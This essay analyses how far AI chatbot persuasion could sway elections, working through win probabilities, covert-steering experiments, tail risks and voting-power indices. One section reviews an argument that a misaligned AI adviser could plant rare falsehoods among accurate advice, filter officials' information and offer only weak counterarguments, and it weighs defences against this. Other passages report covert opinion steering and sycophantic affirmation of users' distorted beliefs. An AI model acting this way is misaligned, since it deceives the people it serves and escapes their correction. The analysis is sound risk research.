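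The forecast error of 4 points, which implies an average miss of 3.2 points on the margin, is roughly right for recent American elections. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters' final surveys with the results of six Senate races rated as toss-ups. Their average misses ranged from 2.1 to 7.15 points, with two pollsters below 3.2 and three above it. Gelman (2024), in *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing*, gives a slightly steeper conversion for the 2024 presidential race, in which a 0.2-point shift in vote share changes win probability by 5 points instead of 4.

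### Why the field estimate doesn't transfer directly

Velez and colleagues picked an easy subject, paid people to chat, and created extra opportunities to make the argument, so the effect on votes for president would probably be smaller.

The chatbot also argued against each user's own view. It opposed basic income with 903 people and favored it with 519. If it moved both groups by 1 point, support for basic income across the whole group fell by only 0.27 points, because the two groups moved in opposite directions. The 1 point measures how far people moved toward whatever the chatbot was arguing, not the net gain for one side.

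A company that wanted Baker to win would push everyone the same way, so it would avoid that cancellation. But in a toss-up, about half of its users would already support Baker and have no vote to switch. If the steering affected only the other half, the gain would drop from 4 points to 2. The steering might also keep some wavering Baker supporters from leaving, which would restore part of the lost gain.

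It is also unclear which direction of persuasion is easier. The covert chatbot moved opponents of basic income by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022. In the single open conversation, supporters moved more than opponents, by 0.42 compared with 0.22. A campaign needs the effect in one direction, and the average of the two could be far from it.

Doubling the shift can also exaggerate the effect on the margin, because the imaginary ballot counted supporters who became neutral as new "no" votes. A voter who goes from Adams to undecided and then stays home moves the margin by one vote, not two. In an experiment by Potter and colleagues, for example, 36 of the 695 people who discussed Biden and Trump with a chatbot changed their vote, or 5.2%. If all 36 had switched from Trump to Biden, the margin would have moved by more than 10 points. It moved by 3.9 points because only five people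 switched directly from Trump to Biden, while the other 31 moved into or out of neutrality, seven of them in Trump's favor.

The candidate experiments by Lin and colleagues allow a rough correction. Their chatbots argued for one candidate to supporters of both, and the results can be used directly as changes in the margin. One open conversation moved the margin by about 2.6 points in the US and 9 in Canada. If covert steering is a tenth as effective as an open conversation, as it was for basic income, it would move the margin among American users by 0.26 points. If 20% of voters use the chatbot, the margin across the electorate would move by 0.05 points, raising the favored candidate's chance of winning by about half a percentage point. Using the Canadian figure, that chance would rise by 1.8 percentage points.

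No experiment has tested whether the one-tenth ratio holds for candidates, but half a point is a better guess than four points for a presidential race between two famous people.

### Open conversations with one voter in 200

Now suppose Baker's campaign persuades 0.5% of voters to have an open conversation about the election, which is already ambitious. When Chen and colleagues offered people $1 to chat, fewer than 1% of those who saw the ad wrote two messages. At that rate, the campaign would have to show a similar ad to more than half of all voters.

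If the conversations have the 21-point effect found in the basic income experiment, they shift the vote share by 0.105 points and the margin by 0.21. Baker's chance of winning a toss-up rises by 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 2.5), or by 0.3 if Baker is 8 points behind. The interval is much narrower than for covert steering because the effect of an open conversation is easy to measure. The 21-point effect almost certainly wouldn't apply to votes for a candidate, and the interval doesn't account for this.

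The table below replaces the generous assumptions one at a time:

| Assumptions, added in order | Gain in a toss-up, American effect | Gain in a toss-up, Canadian effect |
|---|---|---|
| Effect from the candidate experiments instead of 21 points | 0.13 points | 0.45 points |
| Conversations take place a month before the vote, and 40% of the effect remains | 0.05 points | 0.18 points |
| Adams's campaign has 40% of the conversations and Baker's has 60% | 0.01 points | 0.04 points |

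The 40% in the second row comes from the follow-up on policy opinions by Hackenburg and colleagues. Changes in stated votes may last longer. Lin and colleagues estimated that 50% of the change toward Harris and 63% of the change toward Trump remained, using the method that gave about a third for candidate preference. When they assumed that everyone who skipped the second survey had gone back to their original choice, the estimates fell to 37% and 43%. For conversations held in spring, the better figure is the 14% that *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports after five to ten months.

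The last row, for the American effect, shows a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of deciding a toss-up. In the toy election, 5,000 people would have a conversation, and Baker would gain 11 votes on Adams. At that rate, gaining even one percentage point of win probability would require the two campaigns' chatbots to reach nearly half of all voters.

The first row changes the result most. Replacing an unfamiliar policy with two famous candidates divides it by 16, while a month of forgetting divides it by 2.5 and an active opponent divides it by 5.

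A campaign can avoid the second reduction by waiting until the last week, and it may avoid the third if its opponent has no chatbot. But it can't avoid the fact that voters already have firm opinions of a former president. They usually have weaker opinions of candidates for state treasurer, so the original 2.1 points could be closer to the real effect in that kind of race.

### Which inputs matter most

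The estimate multiplies reach, effect, persistence and one-sidedness, so halving any of them halves the shift in the vote. Some of these inputs are better understood than others. The next table starts from the 4.0-point gain for covert steering and changes one input at a time. All the ranges except the interval for the effect are judgments about what is plausible.

| Input | Range | Gain in Baker's chance of winning, in points |
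|---|---|---|
| Effect on users' votes | −1.6 to 3.7 points | −6.4 to 14.4 |
| Share of voters who use the chatbot | 5% to 40% | 1.0 to 7.9 |
| Forecast error | 6 points to 2 points | 2.7 to 7.9 |
| Net one-sidedness | 0.2 to 1 | 0.8 to 4.0 |
| Persistence | 0.4 to 1 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| Baker's forecast margin | 12 points behind to even | 0.05 to 4.0 |

For covert steering in a close race, the size of the effect is the most important input and the only one that could change the sign of the result. With 2,566 people answering the final survey, the estimated gain is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Reducing that to 2 points with the same methods would take more than 70,000 people. That experiment would still be about basic income, so a much smaller one on a real race might be more useful.

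The forecast margin makes the largest proportional difference. The same steering gains about 80 times as much in an even race as in one where Baker is 12 points behind. Analysts can observe this input before the election, but they would have to guess most of the others.

For open conversations, reach is the largest unknown. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, according to Chen and colleagues, which is less than 0.1% of the voters in a presidential election. A popular chatbot that argued openly with everyone who asked it about the election might reach 10% of voters. With the 21-point effect, reaching the Prolific users would raise the chance of winning a toss-up by about 0.3 points, and reaching 10% of voters would raise it by about 35 points. With the American candidate effect, the increases would be about 0.02 and 2.6 points.

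The 35-point figure takes an effect measured in paid conversations about an unfamiliar policy and applies it to an audience that asks about familiar candidates. No group of voters fits both conditions, except perhaps in obscure races.

### Fifty close contests at once

A chatbot that favors one party could affect many races on the same day. Suppose 50 legislative seats are toss-ups, and covert steering moves the margin in each race by 0.4 points toward Baker's party, as in the first calculation. The party's chance of winning each seat rises by 4 percentage points, so it gains two seats on average.

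That average doesn't depend on how the forecast errors in different races are related, but the probability of deciding any particular number of seats does. If the errors are independent, the chatbot has an 87% chance of deciding at least one seat. If the errors are identical, all 50 margins are equal, so the chatbot decides all 50 seats 4% of the time and none 96% of the time, which also averages two.

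Real elections fall in between. Suppose the 4-point error consists of a shared error with a standard deviation of 3 points and a separate local error of about 2.6 in each race. (Squares of independent errors add up, so 9 + 7 = 16, which is 4 squared.) The last column below shows the gain in the party's chance of winning most of the 50 seats, with a coin toss settling a 25–25 split:

| Forecast errors | Average seats gained | Chance of deciding at least one seat | Gain in the chance of winning most of the seats |
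|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 87% | 21 points |
| Mostly shared | 2 | 79% | 5 points |
| Entirely shared | 2 | 4% | 4 points |

Treating the races as independent would therefore overestimate the threat to control of the legislature about fourfold. Independent errors mostly cancel out, so each party wins close to 25 seats and two extra seats often decide control, but when errors are shared, one party usually wins most of the toss-ups and two extra seats rarely change the outcome.

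The 2026 midterms fit the second pattern. Democrats won all six Senate toss-ups that Stevenson examined, and every polling miss of more than 5 points had underestimated them. If the six races had been independent coin tosses, one party would have swept them only one time in 32. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats led by about 9 points in national polls of the House vote but were on track to win it by about 14. Morris attributes most of the miss to pollsters' assumptions about who would vote. Pollsters who make similar assumptions in every race will tend to miss in the same direction.

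It is hard to know in advance how much of the error is shared. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021) describes how the forecasters behind *The Economist*'s 2020 election model had to estimate how polling errors in the 50 states were related. There are 1,225 pairs of states and far too few past elections to estimate the relationships from data alone, so the forecasters relied on strong assumptions. Some of those assumptions were flawed. The forecasters noticed part of the problem only after publishing the forecast and had to relaunch the model.

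The error in the persuasion estimate is also shared across races. If the true effect of covert steering is 3.7 points instead of 1, it is likely to be larger than expected in most of the 50 races at once, so adding races does not narrow the range. Across all 50, the confidence interval of −6 to +14 points of win probability in one toss-up becomes a range from about three seats lost to seven gained. Losing three seats would have ended the Republicans' House majority in 2024, but in 2026 even seven seats would not have changed who controlled the House.

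## When the average is enough and when rare effects matter

An election adds up votes, so the average effect of AI persuasion is enough to calculate the total effect. Step 6 of the argument, that researchers and governments should judge the risk by extreme cases and not by averages, is therefore mostly wrong for elections. It is closer to right when nobody knows how large the average effect will be, or when a single person can do the damage.

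The extreme end of a distribution is its tail. In debates about AI persuasion, the word can mean any of four things:

- an unusually close contest, such as Florida in 2000
- unusually susceptible people, whom a conversation moves much further than it moves most people
- exposure concentrated on a few people, who have most of the persuasive conversations
- a small chance that AI turns out to be far more persuasive than experiments have measured

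A close contest makes small effects more important, so it doesn't support step 6.

### Votes add up

Suppose a chatbot makes each of a million voters half a percentage point more likely to vote for Baker. Baker can expect 5,000 more votes. Now suppose a second chatbot has no effect on 99% of those voters but makes the other 10,000 people 50 percentage points more likely to vote for Baker. Baker can again expect 5,000 more votes. The two chatbots have the same effect on the result, though the second may be much worse for the people it manipulates.

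Researchers couldn't easily distinguish the two chatbots with an ordinary experiment. Deaton and Cartwright explain in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that the difference between two groups' means equals the mean of the individual effects, so researchers can measure the average effect without knowing the effect on any particular person. This isn't true of medians, percentiles or the spread of individual effects, so comparing the groups doesn't by itself show whether a few people moved a lot or everyone moved a little. The average effect is enough for counting votes, as long as it is the effect on votes and not on ratings.

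Researchers can still look for susceptible groups by comparing the average effect on different kinds of people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck did this in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, using 34,000 Americans and 49 campaign ads. The ads moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points across experiments. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and so did people who saw attack ads and people who saw positive ones. This means the average wasn't small because large opposite effects in these groups were cancelling out. But the study could have missed a susceptible 1% of people spread across all the groups.

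Chatbots may affect people more unevenly. In the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelic drugs, strong opponents moved 14.8 scale points toward "yes", but strong supporters moved only 5.6 points toward "no". Lin and colleagues also searched their Canadian and Polish data for traits that predicted larger effects. The best predictor in Canada was trust in AI, and in Poland it was age, with smaller effects on older people. These results are only tentative, because the analyses weren't planned and the best predictor differed between the two countries. A campaign that could identify susceptible voters would get more votes per conversation, but the average effect on the people it talked to would include that gain.

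### A few people with most of the exposure

Exposure to extreme political material is very uneven. Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 were one example, and *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) collects several others. From 2016 to 2019, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-skeptical content in one dataset. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of the exposure to extremist channels.

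This kind of concentration usually means that fewer votes change. Suppose a chatbot discusses the election once with each of 100,000 voters, and each conversation makes the voter 2 percentage points more likely to choose Baker. Baker gains 2,000 votes. If the chatbot instead has 100 conversations with each of 1,000 voters, Baker can't gain more than 1,000 votes. Many of those voters may also have supported Baker from the start, since people who consume a lot of extreme content often seek it out. Multiplying the number of conversations by the effect of one conversation will therefore give too high an estimate when the conversations are concentrated among a few people.

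Budak and colleagues still want platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest users and in extremist groups. They cite research that links social media to hate crimes and civil unrest, which a small number of people can cause, so their reason has little to do with vote totals.

### When susceptible people live in close districts

A national average can be misleading when a country elects its legislature by district. Suppose the million voters live in ten equal districts. One is a toss-up, and the other nine are so safe that no plausible shift would change the winner. The chatbot again makes 10,000 susceptible people 50 points more likely to vote for Baker's party. With a forecast error of 4 points, the result depends on where they live:

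| Where the 10,000 people live | Shift in the close district's margin | Gain in the chance of winning it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all ten districts | 1 point | 9.9 |
| All in the close district | 10 points | 49.4 |
| All in one safe district | 0 points | 0 |

The average effect on the million voters is half a point in every row. An average is still enough to get the right answer if it is the average for the close district.

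Medical researchers have the same problem when they randomize whole clinics or villages. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* gives an example with three clusters of 10 people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100 people, where it is 1. Averaged over people, the effect is 1.4, but averaged over clusters it is 3. Neither number is wrong, because they answer different questions. For a legislature, the question is how many seats change hands, so each district's shift should count in proportion to how close the race is there:

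expected seats gained ≈ sum over districts of (shift in margin × density at a tie)

There is no good evidence that voters in close places are naturally more susceptible to persuasion. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the effect on vote choice was 1.7 points smaller in battleground states, though chance could explain a difference of that size. But a campaign can concentrate its effect in close races by spending its money there.

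### When nobody knows how large the shift will be

Among a million voters, a 50-point shift in 1% of people and a 1% chance of a 50-point shift in everyone both give Baker 5,000 extra votes on average. In the first case Baker gets about 5,000 extra votes, but in the second Baker has a 1% chance of getting half a million and a 99% chance of getting none. Differences in how susceptible people are average out within an election. Uncertainty about how persuasive AI is doesn't, because an error in that estimate affects every voter at once.

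The next table compares a chatbot that is certain to move the margin one point toward Baker with one that has a 10% chance of moving it ten points and otherwise does nothing. Both shift the margin by one point on average, and the forecast error is again 4 points.

| Baker's forecast margin | Gain in win probability from a certain one-point shift | Gain from a 10% chance of a ten-point shift |
|---|---|---|
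| Even | 9.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 4 points behind | 6.8 points | 7.7 points |
| 8 points behind | 1.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 12 points behind | 0.16 points | 3.1 points |

In a toss-up, a ten-point shift would make Baker almost certain to win, raising Baker's chance by 49 percentage points. That is only five times what a one-point shift adds, because most of the ten points just enlarge a likely victory. A 10% chance of the ten-point shift is therefore worth half as much as a certain one-point shift. A candidate who is 8 points behind will probably lose with or without one extra point, but a ten-point shift would give that candidate a 69% chance of winning. In that race, the 10% chance of a ten-point shift is worth about four times as much as the certain point.

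Rare large effects therefore matter most in contests that aren't close, and most elections aren't. This conclusion is nearly the opposite of the argument from narrow margins. In a toss-up, a ten-point shift would need a 20% chance of happening to raise a candidate's chance of winning as much as a guaranteed one-point shift. For a candidate 8 points behind, a 2.6% chance would be enough.

A 2.6% chance of a ten-point shift would be realistic in a presidential election between famous candidates only if AI could have an effect far larger than anyone has measured. If every American voter had one conversation like those in Lin and colleagues' experiment, all with the same candidate's chatbot, the margin would move by about 2.6 points. A ten-point shift would require a system almost four times as persuasive that reached everybody. Linch worries about this kind of system, an AI that persuades better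 than the best humans.

Larger models alone probably won't produce a sudden fourfold jump in persuasion. In an experiment described by Bocconi University, nearly 26,000 Americans read short messages from 24 language models of very different sizes. The messages moved opinions by 5.77 points on average, and the researchers concluded that making models bigger was unlikely to make them much more persuasive. Better post-training has since increased persuasion more than size did. But even the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive moved people only 1.7 times as far as the average conversation. These results make a sudden fourfold jump look unlikely, but we can't estimate its probability from them.

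A surprise is more plausible on an unfamiliar ballot question, and it might come from the number of voters reached, which varies far more than persuasiveness does. If conversations had the same 21-point effect as the open conversation about basic income, just under a quarter of voters would need to have one to move the margin by ten points. No campaign could recruit that many, but a popular chatbot that openly took a side might come closer.

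### When one person is enough

Some harms don't depend on how many people an argument persuades. A single person can attack a candidate, so an argument that persuades nobody else can still lead to an attack.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack because of it that they wouldn't otherwise have carried out. The chance that any given person doesn't is 0.999999. If the cases are independent, the chance that nobody does is that number multiplied by itself a million times, which is about 37%. So:

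chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

With 100,000 users the chance would be about 10%, and with ten million it would be over 99.99%. By comparison, one extra vote among a million would barely help Baker.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this formula in which *p* can differ from case to case. The paper is about dangerous answers from AI models, not dangerous acts by people, but the problem of scale is the same. A model can pass a test of a few thousand queries and still give a dangerous answer once it handles billions.

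The average is nearly enough here too, but it has to be the average probability of an attack. If 99% of a million users would never carry out an attack and the other 10,000 each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one attack is still 63%. Persuasion experiments report the average change in opinions about immigration or basic income, and nobody could work out from that how many users might become violent.

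Independence matters much more. Suppose the danger comes from a faulty update that the company has a 1% chance of releasing. With the update, each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack, and without it no one is at risk. Each user's overall risk is still one in a million, and the expected number of attacks is still one. But the chance of at least one attack is now only 1%, and if the company releases the update, about 100 people will attack someone.

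### Why ordinary experiments miss rare effects

Surgeons often have to judge the risk of a complication they have never seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple rule, which they credit to Hanley. If an event hasn't happened in *n* patients, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

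The rule follows from the same formula. If an event has probability *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so zero cases would be unlikely at any higher rate.

Velez and colleagues had 1,422 people in their covert group. If the researchers had watched all of them for violent acts and seen none, rates of up to 1 in 474 would still have been compatible with the data. At the top of that range, about 2,100 of a million users would become violent. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million participants with no cases among them. If some people would have become violent anyway, the study would also need a large control group.

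A rare effect could occur in an experiment without anyone noticing. If one of those 1,422 people had moved from one end of the five-point attitude scale to the other, the group's average would have changed by 0.003 points. The researchers measured an effect of 0.05 points and could barely distinguish it from zero. People in a crisis may also be less likely to sign up for a study.

Records of ordinary use can help measure rare effects because there are so many of them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of them, or about 1 in 2,100, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality. The 95% confidence interval is 0.045% to 0.052%, which is far more precise than any persuasion experiment could be for something so rare.

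But that interval accounts only for chance variation. If the classification wrongly flagged even one ordinary conversation in 5,000, about 40% of the cases would be false alarms. The true rate could also be higher, since people who act on bad advice may never come back to mention it. There was also no control group, so the data can't show how many of these users would have held the same beliefs without Claude.

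For many harms, the public has even less information. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on the number of conversations in which AI encourages, or fails to discourage, suicide or self-harm among Americans seeking support.

### Putting a number on the tail

Investors use measures such as expected shortfall to compare risks that have the same average but different worst cases. Expected shortfall is the average outcome in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 1% of cases.

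Both versions of the attack example have an expected number of one attack, but they differ in the worst 1% of cases. In those cases, there are about four attacks on average if users act independently and about 100 if the danger comes from the faulty update. A government that looked only at the average would treat the two risks as equal, although 100 attacks at once could overwhelm the police and the courts in a way that one attack wouldn't.

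Expected shortfall is less useful for a single election. Baker either wins or loses, so the probability of winning already describes both outcomes. It is more useful when the harm can vary in size, as with attacks or the number of seats a slanted chatbot changes on one day.

The serious objection to this approach is that without data on rare outcomes, their probabilities are speculative. The expected shortfall of 100 attacks came entirely from an invented 1% chance of a faulty update. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected shortfall for the worst 1% of cases drops to about 10. No experiment could tell those two probabilities apart, so anyone who wants a frightening number can get one by assuming a higher probability.

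The 3/*n* rule doesn't solve this, because people easily mistake the upper limit it gives for an estimate. Suppose one chatbot is tested on 300 people and another on 30,000, and nobody is harmed in either test. The upper limits are 1% and 0.01%, so the first chatbot looks a hundred times as dangerous, when the only difference we know of is that fewer people tested it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about such comparisons, and adds that multiplying several of these limits together compounds the pessimism. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means using everything one knows about a risk and showing the whole range of uncertainty instead of only the worst end.

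Some of the missing data can be collected, at least for the AI's side of the conversation. Automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, shows that an extreme response is possible but not how often it would occur. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that estimates this frequency for a given mix of prompts. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each query in a small set was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated to sets up to hundreds of times larger. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

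These methods work because researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times. They can't do that with a person, who will remember the last conversation. So researchers can feasibly estimate how often a chatbot would encourage violence, but it is much harder to estimate how often someone would act on it.

Any claim about rare effects should therefore come with a threat model, a description of who could cause the harm, by what route and under what conditions. "AI might talk somebody into something terrible" is probably true, but it is too vague for a company to measure. If the concern is that an update will make a chatbot agree with users who believe an election official is plotting against them, the company can test for that before releasing the update and count how often it happens afterwards.

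## Decisions that turn on a few people

In December 2000 the US Supreme Court stopped the Florida recount by five votes to four. If one justice in the majority had voted the other way, the recount could have continued. To change that decision, a persuader would have had to convince one particular person, rather than the 269 anonymous voters needed to reverse the state's result.

When only a few people make a decision, reaching enough of them is a much smaller obstacle. But the average effects researchers have measured are also a poorer guide to how those people will respond, because a judge or a minister may be nothing like a paid participant in an online survey.

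### Power in a small vote

In a toss-up election with a million voters, switching one vote raised Baker's chance of winning by 1 in 50,000. On a court of nine, one judge decides the case whenever the other eight split evenly. If each of the eight is equally likely to vote either way, that happens in 70 of 256 cases, or 27%. A conversation that makes the ninth judge 10 percentage points more likely to favor one side raises that side's chance of winning by 2.7 points. If the other eight are certain to split evenly, the increase is the full 10 points.

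In many voting bodies, some members have more votes than others. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure each member's power. In their method, members join the supporters of a bill one at a time, in random order. The member whose votes first give the bill enough to pass is pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

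For example, a committee might have seven votes, with four needed to pass a bill. Ana has three votes, Ben has two, and Cal and Dee have one each. They can join in support of the bill in 24 orders, and the pivotal member is the one whose votes first bring the total to at least four. Ana is pivotal whenever she joins second or third, which is half the time. She isn't pivotal if she joins first, because three votes aren't enough, or if she joins last, because the others already have four. Each of the others is pivotal in four of the 24 orders.

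| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 43% | 50% |
| Ben | 2 | 29% | 17% |
| Cal | 1 | 14% | 17% |
| Dee | 1 | 14% | 17% |

Ana's power exceeds her share of the votes. Ben has twice as many votes as Cal but no more power, because Ana needs only one ally and any of the other three is enough.

In a divided legislature, a party's power can be very different from its share of seats. If three parties have 49, 48 and 3 of the 100 seats, any two of them make a majority, so each has a third of the power. Persuading the leader of the three-seat party can then affect the outcome as much as persuading the leader of the largest one.

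The index assumes that every order is equally likely, so it reflects the voting rules but not the members' views. On a nine-judge court with four reliable votes on each side, the index gives each judge a ninth of the power, but in practice the judge in the middle has all of it. Someone deciding whom to persuade would need to forecast how the other members will vote, as a campaign does.

A member's power also has to be multiplied by how far a conversation would move that member. One open conversation shifted votes on the imaginary basic income ballot by 21 points, but there is little reason to expect the same shift in a judge, who has read the briefs, argued with colleagues and has to publish reasons. The relevant number is the average effect on people like this judge in this situation, because a randomized experiment can't measure the effect on a single judge.

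### People with special access

One person can make some decisions without a vote. For example, an official can order an investigation, or an employee can hand over a password. An attacker who needs only one employee's password can try to persuade every employee, so the chance of success grows with the number of employees, as in the earlier example of violent acts among a million users.

Suppose 100 employees can each release a dangerous file, and an attacker's chatbot has a 1% chance of persuading each one. The chance that it persuades at least one is 63%. If a particular security officer also has to approve the release, and the chatbot has the same 1% chance of persuading the officer, the attacker's chance of success falls to 0.6%. If any second employee can approve it instead, the chance is still 26%, because the attacker only has to persuade two of the 100.

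These figures depend on the assumption that the chatbot's success with one person is independent of its success with another. That is reasonable for separate conversations with strangers, but much less so if everyone in the building relies on the same AI assistant and the assistant is the source of the error. The error that misleads the employee will then probably mislead the officer too, so the second signature will add little protection.

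### The adviser who is usually right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI and government, is concerned with this second situation. People tend to picture AI persuasion as a sales pitch, it argues, but the greater danger comes from an adviser that officials have good reasons to trust. Its argument has four premises:

1. Officials will rely on AI for advice.
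2. The advice will usually be right, so they will have strong incentives to believe it.
3. A rare, deliberate falsehood will look just like the rest of the advice.
4. Nobody who knows the truth will manage to correct it.

The essay concludes that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, but it doesn't claim that AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. Its main example is a politician who comes to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them.

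The argument also rests on a large assumption, stated openly in the essay, that the AI is far more capable than today's and is trying hard to make officials believe specific false things, either because a foreign state tampered with its training or because it seeks power for itself. The argument covers what would follow in that case, not how likely it is.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Many legislative staff already use AI to summarize bills, though they may not let it make decisions such as whom to fire.

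The second premise is about incentives. In the essay's story, the politician once dismissed the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Officials who check everything will also work more slowly than rivals who don't. If an AI makes 1,000 surprising claims in a year and 990 are true, an official who believes all of them will be wrong ten times, probably fewer than with any human adviser.

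But a good record is weaker evidence than it seems if the AI can choose when to lie. The 990 true claims only show how it behaves when it has no reason to deceive the official. This makes the third premise plausible. An official who checks a random 5% of the claims has only a 5% chance of catching a single planted one. Checking every claim that would lead to a firing, an arrest or a military order would work much better, and there may be only a few such claims a month.

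Such checks work only if the evidence is independent. In the story, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent lately, a think tank publishes a report criticizing the adviser's record, and angry emails arrive from constituents. All of this traces back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find.

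The fourth premise is the most doubtful. The essay points out that people often keep false beliefs despite correction, as tobacco executives did about smoking, and that an AI that filters an official's information can hide the correction. According to the essay, a rival AI might expose the lie, but is unlikely to be both willing and in a position to do so. Even if it did, the official might pick one AI to believe, or dismiss the dispute as an ordinary mistake.

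A case from ordinary life is more encouraging, because it shows that a second AI can lead someone to doubt what a trusted one has told them, even after weeks of conversation. *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 on Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent three weeks becoming convinced, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He began to doubt it after he described it to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. One case can't show how often this works, and Gemini had no reason to collude with ChatGPT.

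### How hard it is to change one mind

The psychology of manipulation gives more reasons for doubt. Many famous techniques are weak or fake. Getting people to agree to a small request before making a larger one explains only about 2% to 3% of the variation in whether they agree to the larger one. James Vicary claimed in 1957 that hidden messages on a cinema screen had increased Coca-Cola sales, but he later admitted he had made up the result. A review of 143 studies found that people with manipulative personalities aren't unusually intelligent, which counts against the idea of an evil genius who can talk anyone into anything.

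Most of this evidence comes from brief encounters, often with strangers. It is therefore strong evidence against an attacker's chatbot being able to persuade an employee in ten minutes, but weaker evidence against persuasion by an assistant that has been useful every day for a year.

Conformity and obedience to authority have much stronger support. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants said which of three lines was as long as a fourth after hearing everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, and 65% obeyed up to the maximum shock.

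These findings support the essay's argument, because an AI that officials treat as an authority, and that also advises everyone around them, would combine the pressure to obey with the pressure to conform. But the same experiments suggest that dissent is a defense. When one other person in Asch's room broke with the group, conformity fell to between 5% and 10%, and it fell even if the dissenter's answer was also wrong. When two other people refused to continue in a version of Milgram's experiment, only 10% of participants went on to the maximum shock.

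An official could therefore get a lot of protection from one or two trusted people who don't rely on the same AI. The essay similarly recommends placing AI systems with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, and not giving the copies of one AI across the government a large shared memory.

No experiment has tested the whole argument. The closest is a study by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot covertly tried to steer users' opinions and barely changed them. But users had only a few weeks to come to trust the chatbot, and it never told them a specific lie about a colleague.

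### How often severe influence happens

News reports and court cases describe people who lost touch with reality, or died by suicide, after long and intense conversations with chatbots. These cases show that such outcomes happen and how they can develop, but not how often they occur, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm or what would have happened to these people without a chatbot.

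For rates, the best source is the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, who counted several warning signs besides distorted views of reality:

| What the classification found | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| The user was extremely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | 0.3% | 300 |
| Claude's replies could severely distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1,300 |
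| The user adopted a distorted view of reality | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| The user did something that didn't fit their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

The last row includes people who sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Some people in the row above ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them showed no regret.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software made up around 40% of all use, so the overall rate understates the risk in personal conversations.

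Claude seldom talked people into something new. Most often, users brought a suspicion or a grand idea, Claude agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer. This makes the findings a poor guide to whether AI could swing an election, but they are relevant to the politician with the longtime adviser. If the politician already distrusts the adviser, a chatbot with no hidden aim could deepen that distrust just by agreeing.

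In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average, so companies that train their models to earn good ratings could make the problem worse. Conversations with this potential became more common in the set between late 2024 and late 2025, though perhaps only because different people were giving ratings.

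All of these figures are shares of conversations, which are easy to misread as shares of people. Suppose each user has 200 conversations a year, and 0.048% of conversations involve a distorted view of reality. If these conversations were scattered at random, about 9% of users would have at least one a year. If each affected user had 50 of them, only about 0.2% of users would be affected. We can't tell from the study which is closer to the truth, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately.

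OpenAI published estimates with both denominators in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first row represents about 560,000 people a week and the second about 1.2 million. Many of them may have had these problems before they used ChatGPT, so the figures show how many vulnerable people it talks to rather than how many it harms.

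The evidence on dependence has the same weakness. In a four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people, those who used the chatbot more reported more loneliness and dependence. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

### What Google DeepMind measured

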